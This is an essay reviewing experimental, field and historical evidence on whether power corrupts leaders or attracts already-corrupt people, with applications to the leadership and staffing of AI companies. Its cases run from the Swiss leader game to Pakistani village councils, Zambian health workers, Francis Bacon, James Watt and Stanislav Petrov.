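A leader may behave worse with more power without having changed inside. Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a model in which leaders weigh money against the discomfort of breaking a norm:

leader's satisfaction = money received − (discomfort per point × points taken beyond the norm)

They assume the discomfort per point falls as power grows. If an extra point is worth 1 to a leader and taking it causes 1.2 in discomfort, the leader will stop at the norm. The same leader will take as many points as possible if more power lowers the discomfort to 0.8.

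But discomfort may be the same however much the leader takes. If breaking the norm feels as bad as losing 100 points, the leader will refuse to break it for a gain of 50 points but will break it for a gain of 150. Adding the fourth option then makes the leader's conduct worse without changing their values.

The choices that Giurge and colleagues recorded fit this second account fairly well. Of the leaders with three options, 25% chose the antisocial one. Of those with four, 29% chose it and another 22% chose the very antisocial one. Most of the increase therefore came from the larger prize. A similar doubt applies to the number of followers. When a leader takes 50 points, a single follower loses 60 points but three followers lose only 20 each, so leaders may feel they are doing less harm to any one person. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to stealing public money, where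 each taxpayer loses very little.

Neither experiment took the extra power away again, though doing so would help to separate the two accounts. Leaders changed by power might stay selfish for a while, whereas leaders who had only responded to a bigger temptation should return to their earlier behaviour.

Both accounts describe a corruption effect, but they differ in what an observer could have known beforehand. If people give in only when a temptation exceeds a fixed threshold, their reaction to a moderate temptation is weak evidence of how they will react to one above that threshold. Someone may have an excellent record with small amounts of influence only because nobody has offered them enough to corrupt them.

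### Whether power brings out existing aims

Another view is that power frees people to do what they already wanted. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, Tyler Sabey, who led the largest review of this research, compares power to caffeine and says it magnifies whatever is already there. If he is right, power should make considerate people more considerate and selfish people more selfish.

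Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh tested this idea in 2001. They distinguished people with a communal orientation, who attend to what others need, from people with an exchange orientation, who keep track of what they are owed. In one experiment, participants sat in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair and then divided tasks between themselves and someone who had not yet arrived. In the professor's chair, communal people took on more of the work, and exchange-oriented people left more of it to the other person.

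Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a comparable pattern for moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In one of their 2012 studies, 102 students wrote about a time when they had power or about an ordinary day, then drew points from a shared pool. Each could take up to ten, but the pool would collapse if the group took too many. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

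These figures show how power could matter a great deal without changing the average. If half of a group has a strong moral identity, power leads one half to take one point more and the other half to take one point less, so the group averages 6.5 in both conditions. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that power has no effect.

Bendahan and colleagues cited both studies when they predicted that honesty would protect leaders, but their data did not support this. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, which may explain some of the conflict. The more important difference is probably that the students in DeCelles's experiment only remembered having power, while the Swiss leaders actually controlled other people's money and could gain a lot by taking it. Someone who has just written about power may act on their ideals because doing so is still easy. The Swiss result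 should count for more as evidence of how leaders react to strong temptation, though a single study of 168 leaders isn't conclusive.

How people think about their power may matter too. Kai Sassenberg and colleagues distinguish seeing power as a responsibility towards others from seeing it as an opportunity to reach one's own goals. Later work linked the responsibility view to taking more advice. Giurge and colleagues mention findings that leaders who hold this view do less harm, but they criticise several studies for demand effects, in which participants work out what the researchers expect and act accordingly. The criticism is reasonable, because telling people that power is a responsibility is close to telling them how to behave.

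Sassenberg's group also found that people were less attracted to power when they thought of it as a responsibility. A job advertisement that stresses duties might therefore discourage some people who mainly want the opportunities power brings, but it could put off conscientious people too.

Leigh Tost and Hana Johnson argue that real authority over subordinates can itself make people feel responsible for them. In one of their experiments, participants with such authority behaved more prosocially by 0.40 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen participant with authority would behave more prosocially than one without it about 61% of the time. Manipulating participants' *sense* of power in the same experiment had almost no effect (0.06). The result for authority is the opposite of what happened in the Swiss game, where leaders' only task was to divide money. People may feel more responsible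 for subordinates when they have to work with them.

Culture may also influence how power affects people. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) carried out four studies with 447 people and a small meta-analysis. People with power were more corrupt than those without it if they had an individualist outlook, but less corrupt if they had a collectivist outlook, which puts more weight on the group. One of the studies compared samples from Britain and China. The pattern fits the idea that people use power to pursue the goals they already have, but with only four studies and so few participants, chance may have had a large effect on the results.

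### Leaders who fear losing their position

The risk of losing power seems to lead some leaders to put keeping it ahead of their group's interests. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on whether leaders serve their group or themselves. Leaders usually acted in line with the group's goals. Those with a strong dominance motive, meaning a wish to control others, acted differently, but only when they might lose their position. They then withheld valuable information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable member from influencing the task. Leaders who cared little about dominance did none of this, even when their position was equally insecure.

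A follow-up, *On keeping your enemies close* (2012), found that powerful leaders also tried to stay physically close to a group member who threatened their position, partly to keep watch on that person. An outsider could easily mistake this closeness for mentoring.

These results suggest that sharing information and promoting talented people is better evidence of responsibility when a talented subordinate could realistically replace the leader. When the leader is secure, the same behaviour is little evidence either way, because dominant leaders in the experiments behaved this way too. Sidelining such a subordinate would be a warning sign, unless there is a good independent reason for it.

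When their group was competing with another, dominant leaders stopped sabotaging their own members. Maner and Mead did not study how these leaders treated the rivals or anyone else, so a leader's cooperation with their own group during competition isn't evidence that they would use power well towards outsiders. In a race between companies, a leader could look selfless to employees only because the company has rivals.

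### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Four recent ones seem to reach different conclusions about power.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcome | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabey and colleagues (2025) | 1,712 effects, 269,534 people | Attention, thinking, feelings, bold or cautious behaviour | Power goes with more positive feelings and bolder behaviour |
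| Zhu and colleagues (2024) | 106 effects, 14,871 people | Helping, giving and cooperating after a temporary experience of power | No significant overall effect |
| Zhang and Wei (2024) | 132 samples | Unethical behaviour | More of it with power, less with status |
| Wei and Jiao (2025) | 245 samples | Bold or cautious behaviour | Feeling powerful explains behaviour better than actual power |

The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. In *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), Sabey and colleagues tested a well-known theory that power directs people's attention to rewards and makes them act more freely. They found good support for it, and found that power affected behaviour mainly through feelings. But both good and bad behaviour can support the theory, since a bolder person may interrupt a bully or take a colleague's money. Sabey's remark about magnifying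 what is there is his interpretation of this research. The summary of the results doesn't mention a test of whether people's earlier character determined whether they behaved well or badly.

Prosocial and unethical behaviour aren't simple opposites either. Someone with power might give generously to charity and also break an inconvenient rule. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) could therefore find no average change in generosity even though *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) found that power goes with more wrongdoing.

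Zhang and Wei also separated power from status, meaning the respect a person has from others. Status went with less unethical behaviour. One explanation is that respected people have a reputation to protect, whereas powerful people can act without anyone's approval. Real leaders usually have both power and status, so the two effects may cancel out in a study that doesn't separate them.

Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the true effects vary between and within studies with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. If they follow a bell curve around an average of about −0.1, nearly a quarter of them would be increases in prosocial behaviour of more than 0.4 standard deviations, and about a third would be decreases of more than 0.4. You would expect roughly this much variation if the effect of power depends on the person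 or the situation.

Visibility made the largest difference. When others could see the behaviour, power made people more prosocial by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could, the estimated effect was −0.37, which was not quite statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two estimates was significant. This agrees with the experiment in which a prison drama made people give more only when the experimenter was watching, and it gives observers another reason to discount public generosity from powerful people. People with power also helped more when an appeal mentioned a benefit to themselves, but not when it was altruistic.

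The size of the visibility effect is doubtful, though. It rests on ten results from public settings, and four of the largest appear to come from two experiments that were each listed twice, once as unpublished work and once as a published article. The paired entries have the same group sizes and the same proportions of women. For at least twenty results in the list of studies, the published confidence interval does not contain the estimate, often because the two have opposite signs. These could be printing errors that never entered the calculations. Until someone checks, the finding is a reason to be suspicious of public good deeds, but it doesn't reliably show how much to discount them.

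Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between Eastern and Western samples, with estimates of −0.13 and 0.02. This suggests that nationality alone is a poor guide, though it doesn't directly contradict Cai and colleagues, who looked at corruption and partly at individual outlook.

The type of power may explain some of the remaining disagreement. According to Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, actual power makes people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly makes them more cautious, which partly cancels out the boldness. An experiment that only makes people feel powerful would miss this caution, which could reflect a sense of responsibility or simply a fear of making serious mistakes.

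To the extent that a review draws on surveys of people who already have power, selection effects can bias its results. A large sample doesn't help, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every survey in the same way.

### How far the laboratory results reach

Many experiments on power ask participants to remember having power instead of giving them any. This is cheap and easy, but participants may guess what the study is about. Their memories might also affect their behavior for reasons other than power. For example, someone who remembers managing a team may also be thinking about work, success and being older.

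Some well-known results of this kind have failed to replicate. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported an experiment in which people recalled either having power or lacking it, then drew a letter E on their foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew the E so that it read correctly from their own point of view, compared with 12% of those who recalled lacking it. The result became a standard example of how power makes people ignore other perspectives. When a large collaboration called Many Labs 3 repeated the test at about twenty sites, it did not find the effect. Some findings about "power poses" also failed to replicate. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 people and found that expansive postures made them feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or their willingness to take risks.

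Fraud has also damaged the field. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, admitted in 2011 that he had invented data, and journals retracted more than fifty of his papers. He had studied power and morality, and in 2019 Giurge and colleagues still cited a paper he co-wrote on power and moral thinking. Some of his co-authors collected their own data, and investigators did not find that they had known about the fraud, so his name on a paper doesn't prove that its results are false. But readers need to find out where such a paper's data came from before relying on it. The Swiss game does not depend on any of his work.

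Even the best experiments used students, most of them about 21 years old and studying business. Their decisions were anonymous, they would never have to face the people they had harmed, and nobody could punish or dismiss them. Real leaders usually have boards, journalists and colleagues to worry about, which should make them more careful. But they may also hold power for decades among people who depend on them and rarely disagree with them. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the effect of power, and there is no obvious way to tell which from the experiments alone.

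Random assignment makes these experiments useful, but it also gives power to many people who would never have looked for it. The average effect across all students will underestimate the effect on people who reach high office if power affects ambitious people more strongly, but may overestimate it if ambitious people have already had years of practice in handling influence.

The most serious gap is that none of these games gave leaders a problem they had spent years trying to solve. The Swiss experiments show that people with ordinary motives take more money when they get more power over it. Someone devoted to preventing a disaster might find the money easy to refuse, yet be unable to accept that another group has a better plan.

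Other changes may be more dangerous in such a person. Bendahan and colleagues' review of earlier experiments cites findings that powerful people become overconfident and pay less attention to advice. Neither change requires greed, and a leader sincerely trying to solve the problem may not notice them, because ignoring a critic can feel like staying focused on the mission. These findings need the same caution as the rest of the field, but they are closer to the failure Dai worried about than behavior in a game about dividing money.

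## Field studies of who seeks office and how they perform

Laboratory games give power to people who did not ask for it, but in real organisations people have to want a position and be chosen for it. Researchers can therefore advertise the same job in different ways and see who applies and what happens afterwards.

### Village councils in Pakistan

The most direct evidence comes from *Good Politicians* (Gulzar and Khan, 2023). Shortly before the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa elected new village councils in 2015, the researchers worked with a local charity to encourage 9,310 randomly selected people in 192 villages, effectively all men, to consider running.

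Everyone heard basic facts about how to stand for office, and in 48 villages they heard nothing more. In another 72, they also heard that councillors could improve schools and health facilities and look after the poor. In the remaining 72, they heard that office would bring respect, influence, useful connections and an easier entry into politics for their children. This personal message was close to what most Pakistanis already believed. In a 2022 Gallup survey, 81% agreed that people enter politics to gain influence and status, and only 28% agreed that they do so to serve their community.

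About 3% of those who heard only the facts became candidates. Candidacy was 1.8 percentage points, or 86%, higher with the community message than with the personal-benefit message. Compared with the facts alone, the community message seems to have raised candidacy by about 1 point and the personal-benefit message seems to have lowered it by 0.9, but neither difference is statistically clear. The chance of winning a seat was about 1% in the personal-benefit villages and more than double that, 1.2 points higher, with the community message. So stressing duties did not put people off on balance, and voters were willing to elect those who came forward.

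A year later, Gulzar and Khan asked 1,318 residents how they would divide a village budget, and compared their answers with how each council had decided to divide it. To measure the gap, they squared the percentage-point difference for each type of spending, added the squares and took the square root. If residents wanted 60% for services and 40% for roads, but the council chose 20% and 80%, the gap would be about 57 points. The actual gap averaged 68 points in the villages that heard only the facts, mainly because residents wanted services such as water and schools while councils preferred roads and other construction.

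The gap was 9.4 points, or 13.4%, smaller in the community-message villages than in the personal-benefit ones. That difference was about $3,800, in councils with a median budget of about $20,000. Residents were also 17 percentage points more likely to say they were satisfied with the chosen projects. The spending result is less certain than the results on candidacy and election, because Gulzar and Khan registered only those two outcomes in advance and because the spending estimate is only about twice its standard error.

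### Why the message had to be public

The charity's staff met each man privately for 10 to 15 minutes, then held a public meeting in the village. In some villages they gave the community or personal message only in private, in some only in public, and in others at both meetings. The table shows how much the community message changed each outcome compared with the personal one.

| Where people heard the message | Candidacy (percentage points) | Election (percentage points) | Gap between spending and residents' wishes (points) |
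| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private meeting only | −0.4 | +0.3 | +9.4 |
| Public meeting only | +2.2 | +1.1 | −18.2 |
| Both | +3.8 | +2.3 | −18.8 |

None of the private-only differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Each row compares only 48 villages, so a private message might still raise candidacy by about a point, but it clearly had a smaller effect than the combination.

The community message had no apparent effect in one-to-one conversations, which suggests that it did not work by privately reminding people of their wish to help. Gulzar and Khan think it had to be public because running for office is a public act, and a man who wants to help may stay out if his neighbours will assume he is in it for himself. A public message about service makes it more believable that he is running to help.

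Unfortunately, it does this for selfish candidates too, since someone who wants status can now run without looking greedy. A third possibility is that the meeting prompted neighbours to agree on a suitable person and press him to run. He might then serve them well because he owes them something, whatever he privately wants.

Some evidence supports the first and third explanations. Before hearing any message, the men said how much they agreed with certain statements, for example that elected representatives serve people by solving their problems. Among those who agreed most, the community message raised candidacy by 2.6 points compared with the personal one. But it is easy to agree with such statements, and the men may have done so to look good.

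The community message produced a 1.8-point increase in the share of men who ran and said that their clan or neighbourhood had nominated them. That is as large as the whole increase in candidacy. These are candidates' own reports, and many politicians claim that others urged them to run. But if the reports are roughly accurate, most of the extra candidates were men whom others had asked to run.

The size of the spending effect is another reason to doubt that better motives explain everything. With about 48 sampled men per village, a difference of 1.2 percentage points in the share elected is about 0.6 of a councillor on a council of 10 to 15. A single member can matter, especially as chairperson, and the community message did put more of the sampled men into leading positions and on committees. But the message may also have changed what the other councillors thought their neighbours expected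 of them. Gulzar and Khan found no increase in how often residents met councillors, but they had no data on what residents demanded when they met and could not rule out that the demands became tougher.

The experiment therefore shows that the way people talk about an office can affect who holds it and how the council behaves, but not that the new councillors had purer motives. If the council's behaviour changed mainly because of what people expected of it, an observer would learn more about a leader's likely conduct by finding out who could shame or replace them than by studying their character.

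### Ambitious health workers in Zambia

A recruitment drive in Zambia gave almost the opposite result. In 2010, the government was hiring community health assistants to visit households in remote areas. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. One invited people who wanted to serve their community, while the other invited applicants to "gain skills and boost your career" and mentioned promotion to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer.

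Officials worried that the career poster would attract people who didn't care about the villagers. This may be only partly right. In the researchers' model, a person applies if the job's material benefits plus the satisfaction of helping are worth more than what they could get elsewhere. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose the material benefits are worth 5. A person who could get 6 elsewhere will apply if they value helping at more than 1, while a more talented person who could get 12 elsewhere has to value it at more than 7.

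If the job also offers a career ladder worth 2, the first person will apply even if they don't care about helping at all, but the second still has to value helping at more than 5. The ladder attracts some less talented people who are indifferent to the work, along with talented people who care a great deal about it. An employer who hires the most talented applicants will mostly get people who care.

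The data roughly fit this account. Among 1,585 applicants who came to interviews, those who had seen the career poster had better exam results, and 25% of them aimed for a higher-ranked job, compared with 19% of the others. They scored slightly lower on concern for the community, though the difference could be due to chance. The top applicants showed no such difference, and the selection panels weighed skill heavily. The recruits they chose in the career-poster districts were therefore more talented than those chosen elsewhere and about equally devoted to the community.

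All the recruits then trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion. Those who had responded to the career poster put more weight on career benefits before the training, but by the end the two groups gave similar answers. Any later difference in performance should therefore come mainly from who had applied. This is an advantage over the Pakistani experiment, where the public message could have affected councillors' behaviour directly.

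The career-poster recruits made 29% more household visits and organised twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. These differences appeared in the workers' own reports, clinic records and a household survey. The ambitious recruits didn't use the job just as a stepping stone. They were no more likely to leave than the other recruits, and by 2019 only five of the 307 people who first took up the post had applied for higher professional training.

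This is good evidence against assuming that an appeal to ambition will produce bad service. It is weaker evidence about ambition itself, because the career poster attracted people who were both more skilled and more ambitious, and their skill may explain most of the difference. It also provides little evidence about power-seeking as this debate defines it. A health assistant who hopes to become a nurse wants a better job, and can get it by becoming more useful. The community poster promised that the successful applicant would be "a respected leader", and on arrival the career-poster recruits put less weight on respect and status in the community than the others did.

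That detail helps to reconcile the findings from Zambia and Pakistan. The personal message in Pakistan offered influence and recognition, while the Zambian poster offered a profession. The two jobs also reward different qualities. A health worker does well by making visits and treating people competently. A councillor decides how to use other people's money, and skill is less of a safeguard against selfishness in that job.

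Novelty might also explain both results, because the more successful message in each country was the unusual one. Pakistanis already associated politics with personal gain, so an appeal to service was new. Informal health work in Zambia was already a form of community service, so an appeal to career ambition was new. A new message might work by reaching capable people whom the usual one had missed. If so, neither experiment shows which motive is better to appeal to, and a field that has always recruited idealists might benefit from also recruiting some people who want to advance their careers.

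### Honesty and the attractions of public office

Two studies of students suggest that the kind of person an office attracts depends on what people expect to gain from it. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year university students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals that an honest person would exceed less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who were less generous in another game were also more likely to want one.

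Hanna and Wang then gave the short die-rolling task to 165 government nurses whose attendance researchers had checked at random over two years. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. Direct questions about bribery and success at work did not predict their absences, perhaps because people can see which answer sounds respectable.

The link is modest. The nurses were already working in the system when they rolled the die, so those who cheated may have been dishonest before they joined, or they may have learned at work that cheating goes unpunished. The student results support the first explanation, since office could not yet have corrupted most of the students, but the students were a different group from the nurses.

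Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries, showed the reverse pattern. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found that more honest students preferred public service. The 862 participants studied law, economics or political science at the University of Copenhagen, and people with degrees in these fields dominate the upper levels of the Danish civil service. They had to think of a number, watch a die roll on a screen and say whether they had guessed correctly, 40 times in all. An honest student would be right about one time in six, so the researchers estimated how often each student cheated as follows:

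estimated cheating rate = 6/5 × (share of guesses reported as correct − 1/6)

A student who claimed 20 correct guesses out of 40 would have an estimated cheating rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the others. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. Wanting to join the civil service is a weak sign of honesty in Denmark and a weak sign of dishonesty in India.

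Attitudes to money seem to explain part of why the more honest Danish students preferred public jobs. Students who cared most about pay were less honest and less interested in public jobs, while those who gave more to charity were more honest and more interested. Controlling for these two differences reduced the link between honesty and career choice by 30%. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones.

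The studies differ in too many ways to prove that corruption explains the contrast between the two countries, but differing rewards are a plausible explanation. A dishonest person has more reason to join a service that offers chances to take bribes than one that offers modest pay and close supervision. If this explanation is right, what we can infer about someone's motive from their wanting a position depends on what the position offers at the time.

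The Danish result on pay seems to conflict with the Zambian one, where better rewards did no harm. The results may differ because the Zambian panels could pick talented applicants, who had good alternatives. Choosing for talent might not protect honesty in the same way. Barfort and colleagues found no sign that students' dishonesty was related to their school grades, and Hanna and Wang concluded that selecting the most able applicants would not change the average tendency towards corruption. A company that hires only brilliant people could therefore end up with staff who are devoted to its mission but no more honest than average.

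### Leaders chosen by lot

If competing for power attracts the wrong people or makes them worse, leaders chosen by chance should behave differently from those who competed for the job. The studies that compare the two are group experiments, not field studies, but they are relevant because they vary how leaders are chosen.

In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues gave small groups a survival task. Groups with a randomly chosen leader did better than groups with a systematically selected one. In a second experiment, groups with a random leader also did better than groups with no leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision. Other participants who were asked to predict the results did not expect this. Haslam and colleagues suggest that systematically selected leaders may assert their superiority and so weaken members' sense of being on the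 same side.

The result probably depends on how good the formal selection method is, and choosing leaders at random may look good only when compared with a poor one. The formal method in these experiments was to appoint whoever scored highest on a leadership questionnaire, which may be a poor measure of skill at surviving in the wild. In a 1965 experiment, groups did best when their leader was the person with the most ability at the task.

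In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues were more concerned with hubris, which they define as the abuse of power by overconfident people who benefit themselves at the expense of others. They argue that such people take winning a contest as a sign that they are exceptional, when luck may have played a large part, and so feel entitled to more. In their study, some leaders were chosen by competition, some by lottery, and some by a lottery among candidates who had already done well in a competition. The leaders then made decisions in a task based on the game that Bendahan and colleagues had used to measure corruption.

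Combining competition with a lottery significantly reduced hubris in leaders, according to Lab Manager's *An element of random selection could help prevent hubris in leaders*. Overconfident leaders chosen partly by lot misused their power less than overconfident leaders chosen by competition alone. Selection alone is hard to credit for this difference, because both groups were overconfident. The contest itself seems to have contributed, so some of the damage people attribute to holding power may begin before anyone takes office.

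An AI company's leaders have usually won several contests in a row for talent, investment and customers. If the laboratory result applies to them, they would be especially likely to think they deserve control, even if they started out sincere. But the experiment involved temporary leaders and small payments, and a founder might learn from years of setbacks how much depended on luck.

The historical evidence on lotteries is suggestive at best. Berger and colleagues report that from 1718 the University of Basel chose professors by lot from shortlists of up to three, because powerful families had been interfering in appointments. They also cite a comparison between Venice, which used lotteries to help choose its ruler and stayed stable for centuries, and Genoa, which adopted them much later and suffered civil wars between rival clans. These lotteries were mostly meant to stop families from monopolising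 office. Venice and Genoa also differed in too many ways for the comparison to show what the lotteries achieved, let alone whether they made rulers humbler.

### Following the same people into office

The best way to separate selection from corruption outside the laboratory is to follow people from before they gain power. Suppose researchers find that 20% of an election's future winners and 20% of its future losers falsify their expenses at work. Three years later, 35% of the winners and 25% of the losers do so. The rate has risen by 15 percentage points among winners and 5 among losers, so holding office probably accounts for about 10 points of the winners' increase. If 35% of the winners had been falsifying their expenses from the start, selection would explain their conduct.

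None of the experiments above does all of this. Gulzar and Khan followed councils for a second year in one district and found signs that the better match between spending and residents' wishes had lasted, but they did not measure individual councillors' conduct before the election. Hanna and Wang's two years of attendance records all date from after the nurses took the job. Ashraf and colleagues followed people from their applications through their work on the job, but health assistants have very little power that could corrupt them.

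Economists have estimated how holding office affects politicians' wealth by comparing winners with similar candidates who lost. Eggers and Hainmueller reported in 2009 that British Conservatives who narrowly won a seat in Parliament after the Second World War died almost twice as rich as those who narrowly lost. They found no such difference among Labour politicians. Fisman, Schulz and Vig found in 2014 that the assets of winners in Indian state elections grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up.

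Both candidates in each pair had wanted office enough to run for it, so wanting office can't easily explain why the winners ended up richer. But their extra wealth doesn't show that office made them worse. Some of the money came from legal outside work, and, as in the Swiss experiments, the losers might have taken the same opportunities if they had had them. The difference between the British parties also shows that office doesn't enrich everyone equally, even in the same parliament.

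### How far a village council resembles an AI company

The councils in the Pakistani study held power that was constrained in nearly every respect. Each represented about 6,500 voters and had a budget fixed by a legal formula. Members could lose the next election, and their neighbours could see whether the drains had improved. The head of a frontier AI company, by contrast, may control billions of dollars and decide how to release a system that affects people in every country, most of whom have no vote on the matter. Some of that leader's mistakes could be irreversible.

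The measure of good performance doesn't transfer well either. Gulzar and Khan could ask residents what they wanted and compare the answers with a budget. The public disagrees about what AI companies should do, and many people have had no reason to think about the technical choices involved. A leader could follow public opinion and still cause a disaster. Heroic responsibility has its strongest appeal when a leader could prevent a disaster by ignoring public opinion, and the Pakistani results don't help us judge those cases.

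The studies are also most informative about people who were undecided. The extra candidates in Pakistan would not have run without some encouragement, and the extra applicants in Zambia would not have applied without a poster about careers. The founder of an AI company is more likely to be someone who would have pursued the role whatever anyone said. Changing how people talk about AI leadership might therefore bring in better rivals and successors without affecting the people already in charge.

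The resemblance is closer for ordinary staff, because an AI company, like a civil service, hires thousands of people through advertisements and interviews, and can choose whether to emphasise its mission, the salary or the career. Those employees have some influence because they run the safety tests, write the reports that leaders rely on and can refuse to go along with a bad decision. The Danish and Zambian results suggest that the message and the pay both affect who applies, although a good hiring panel can keep much of the talent that high rewards attract. They don't show whether people hired this way would stand up to a leader who was making a serious mistake, which is a rarer test than turning up for work or reporting a die roll honestly.

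## Historical cases from science, invention and finance

The LessWrong commenter named Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov as people whom power did not corrupt. Bacon is a poor example, historians disagree about Watt, and Petrov's case hardly tests the claim.

### Francis Bacon

People now remember Francis Bacon (1561–1626) for arguing that science should rest on observation and experiment, but he was also a lawyer and politician. He took charge of the Court of Chancery in 1617 and became Lord Chancellor in 1618. In 1621 Parliament accused him of taking money from people whose cases came before him.

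British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 3* prints all 28 charges against Francis Bacon with his answers. He confessed to corruption and renounced any defence, but gave his own account of each payment. He said that most of the money arrived after he had decided the case, and that some of it was a loan or a New Year's gift. He admitted that four of the payments, including one of £500, came while the case was still open. He also accepted £1,000 from French wine merchants after pressing London's vintners to buy their stock, and he thought he had detained the most stubborn vintners for a day or two.

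The Lords unanimously found him guilty. According to British History Online, they fined him £40,000, sent him to the Tower of London for as long as the king wished, and barred him from office and Parliament for life. The king released him within days and cancelled the fine.

Before he confessed, Bacon had told the king that he never had a bribe in mind when giving judgment. Litigants then often gave judges presents. Bacon also had powerful enemies in Parliament, where members were angry about royal monopolies, and according to Early Stuart Libels, he had certified the disputed patents for gold and silver thread. Grub Street Project's *Francis Bacon (1561–1626)*, which reproduces a Victorian biography, adds that he had ruled against the first two people who complained of paying him, and that nobody later managed to overturn his decisions.

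The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because people who paid and won had no reason to complain. The earliest complaints would therefore come from losers even if payments usually worked. Several of the later charges concern people who paid and won. The decisions that nobody overturned are better evidence that Bacon judged fairly, but the payments did harm whether or not he did. In British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 1*, Aubrey, one of the first complainants, describes borrowing £100 at interest to give to Bacon, on his lawyer's advice, to speed up his case.

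In his plea for mercy, Bacon wrote that nearly all of the payments were about two years old or more, whereas people with a habit of corruption usually get worse. If he was right about the dates, he took most of the money in his first two years or so as a judge, when many people were bringing him presents. He seems more like a man in debt who met a large temptation as soon as he got the job than one whom power slowly corrupted. He had also been lax about such things earlier. In 1597 he offered a valuable court clerkship to the son of the head of Chancery, on condition that the father helped Bacon get a better post.

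Judged by these markers, Francis Bacon's record is mixed. In a letter of 1592, quoted in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum's *Francis Bacon*, he told his uncle that he had taken "all knowledge to be my province" and wanted office because it would let him direct more minds than his own. He was claiming to want power as a means, and his later conduct supports the claim, since he published his main work on scientific method while he was Lord Chancellor and returned to study after his fall. He also put principle ahead of his career in 1593, when he opposed the queen's timetable for new taxes. He then lost out on two legal offices, partly because he would not admit that he had been wrong.

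But he also courted whoever was in favour. He attached himself to the Earl of Essex and later helped to prosecute him for treason. He then promised the king's new favourite, the future Duke of Buckingham, that he would "break into twenty pieces" before Buckingham suffered the least fall. At 32 he had refused to apologise to a queen, but in 1617, at 56, he saved his position with what Grub Street Project calls "the most profuse apologies" after opposing a marriage that Buckingham wanted.

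Someone can be devoted to one problem and still be careless with unrelated power. An observer in 1616 could have correctly predicted that Bacon would still care about science ten years later, but could have inferred very little from that about whether he would take money from litigants.

### James Watt

In 1765, Watt thought of condensing a steam engine's steam in a separate chamber. Older engines wasted fuel because they heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. He patented the idea in 1769 and worked as a surveyor to support his family while he tried to make it practical. The first commercial engines started work in 1776. Those eleven years are good evidence that he cared about the problem, although he also hoped to profit from solving it.

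In 1775 Parliament extended James Watt's steam engine patent to 1800. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, typically charged mine owners a third of the value of the fuel the new engine saved. They also sued competitors, winning a verdict in 1793 against Edward Bull, a former employee who built engines of his own design, and a judgment in 1799 against Jabez Hornblower and his backer. The second case destroyed Hornblower's business, and he was in a debtors' prison by 1803.

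The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that the patent slowed the Industrial Revolution. By their figures, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent lasted, and more than 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. They also say engine efficiency barely improved under the patent, but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

Two other economists, George Selgin and John Turner, dispute the most serious part of this charge, that Watt held back high-pressure steam. High-pressure engines could work without a condenser, so his patent did not stop anyone from building them. Most engineers avoided them because they thought they were too dangerous. Selgin and Turner suggest that the patent may even have sped up their development, by giving Richard Trevithick a reason to look for a design that didn't infringe it.

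Watt's defenders can also point out that his first backer went bankrupt, and that Boulton might not have invested without a long patent. The growth after 1800 may have had other causes, such as cheaper iron and more factories. The patent clearly hurt rivals who wanted to use a condenser, but it is still uncertain whether it delayed steam power as a whole.

None of this shows that power changed Watt. He wanted protection for his invention before he had a successful business, and he defended it in much the same way afterwards. His warnings about high-pressure steam are hard to interpret, because boilers did explode and kill people, but the warnings also favoured his own product. His influence was also fairly limited, because he controlled only one way of building engines, and only until the patent ran out.

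### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

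Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date. The public heard nothing about the incident until the 1990s. Petrov usually said that he had only been doing his job, which is almost the opposite of claiming heroic responsibility.

Analysts disagree about how close the world came to war, because he could not launch anything and his commanders would have had other information. Even if his decision prevented a war, he had not sought this influence, held it for only a few minutes, and could not have used it to get anything else. His case is evidence of good judgement under pressure, but it cannot show whether he would have resisted corruption, which takes time and something to gain.

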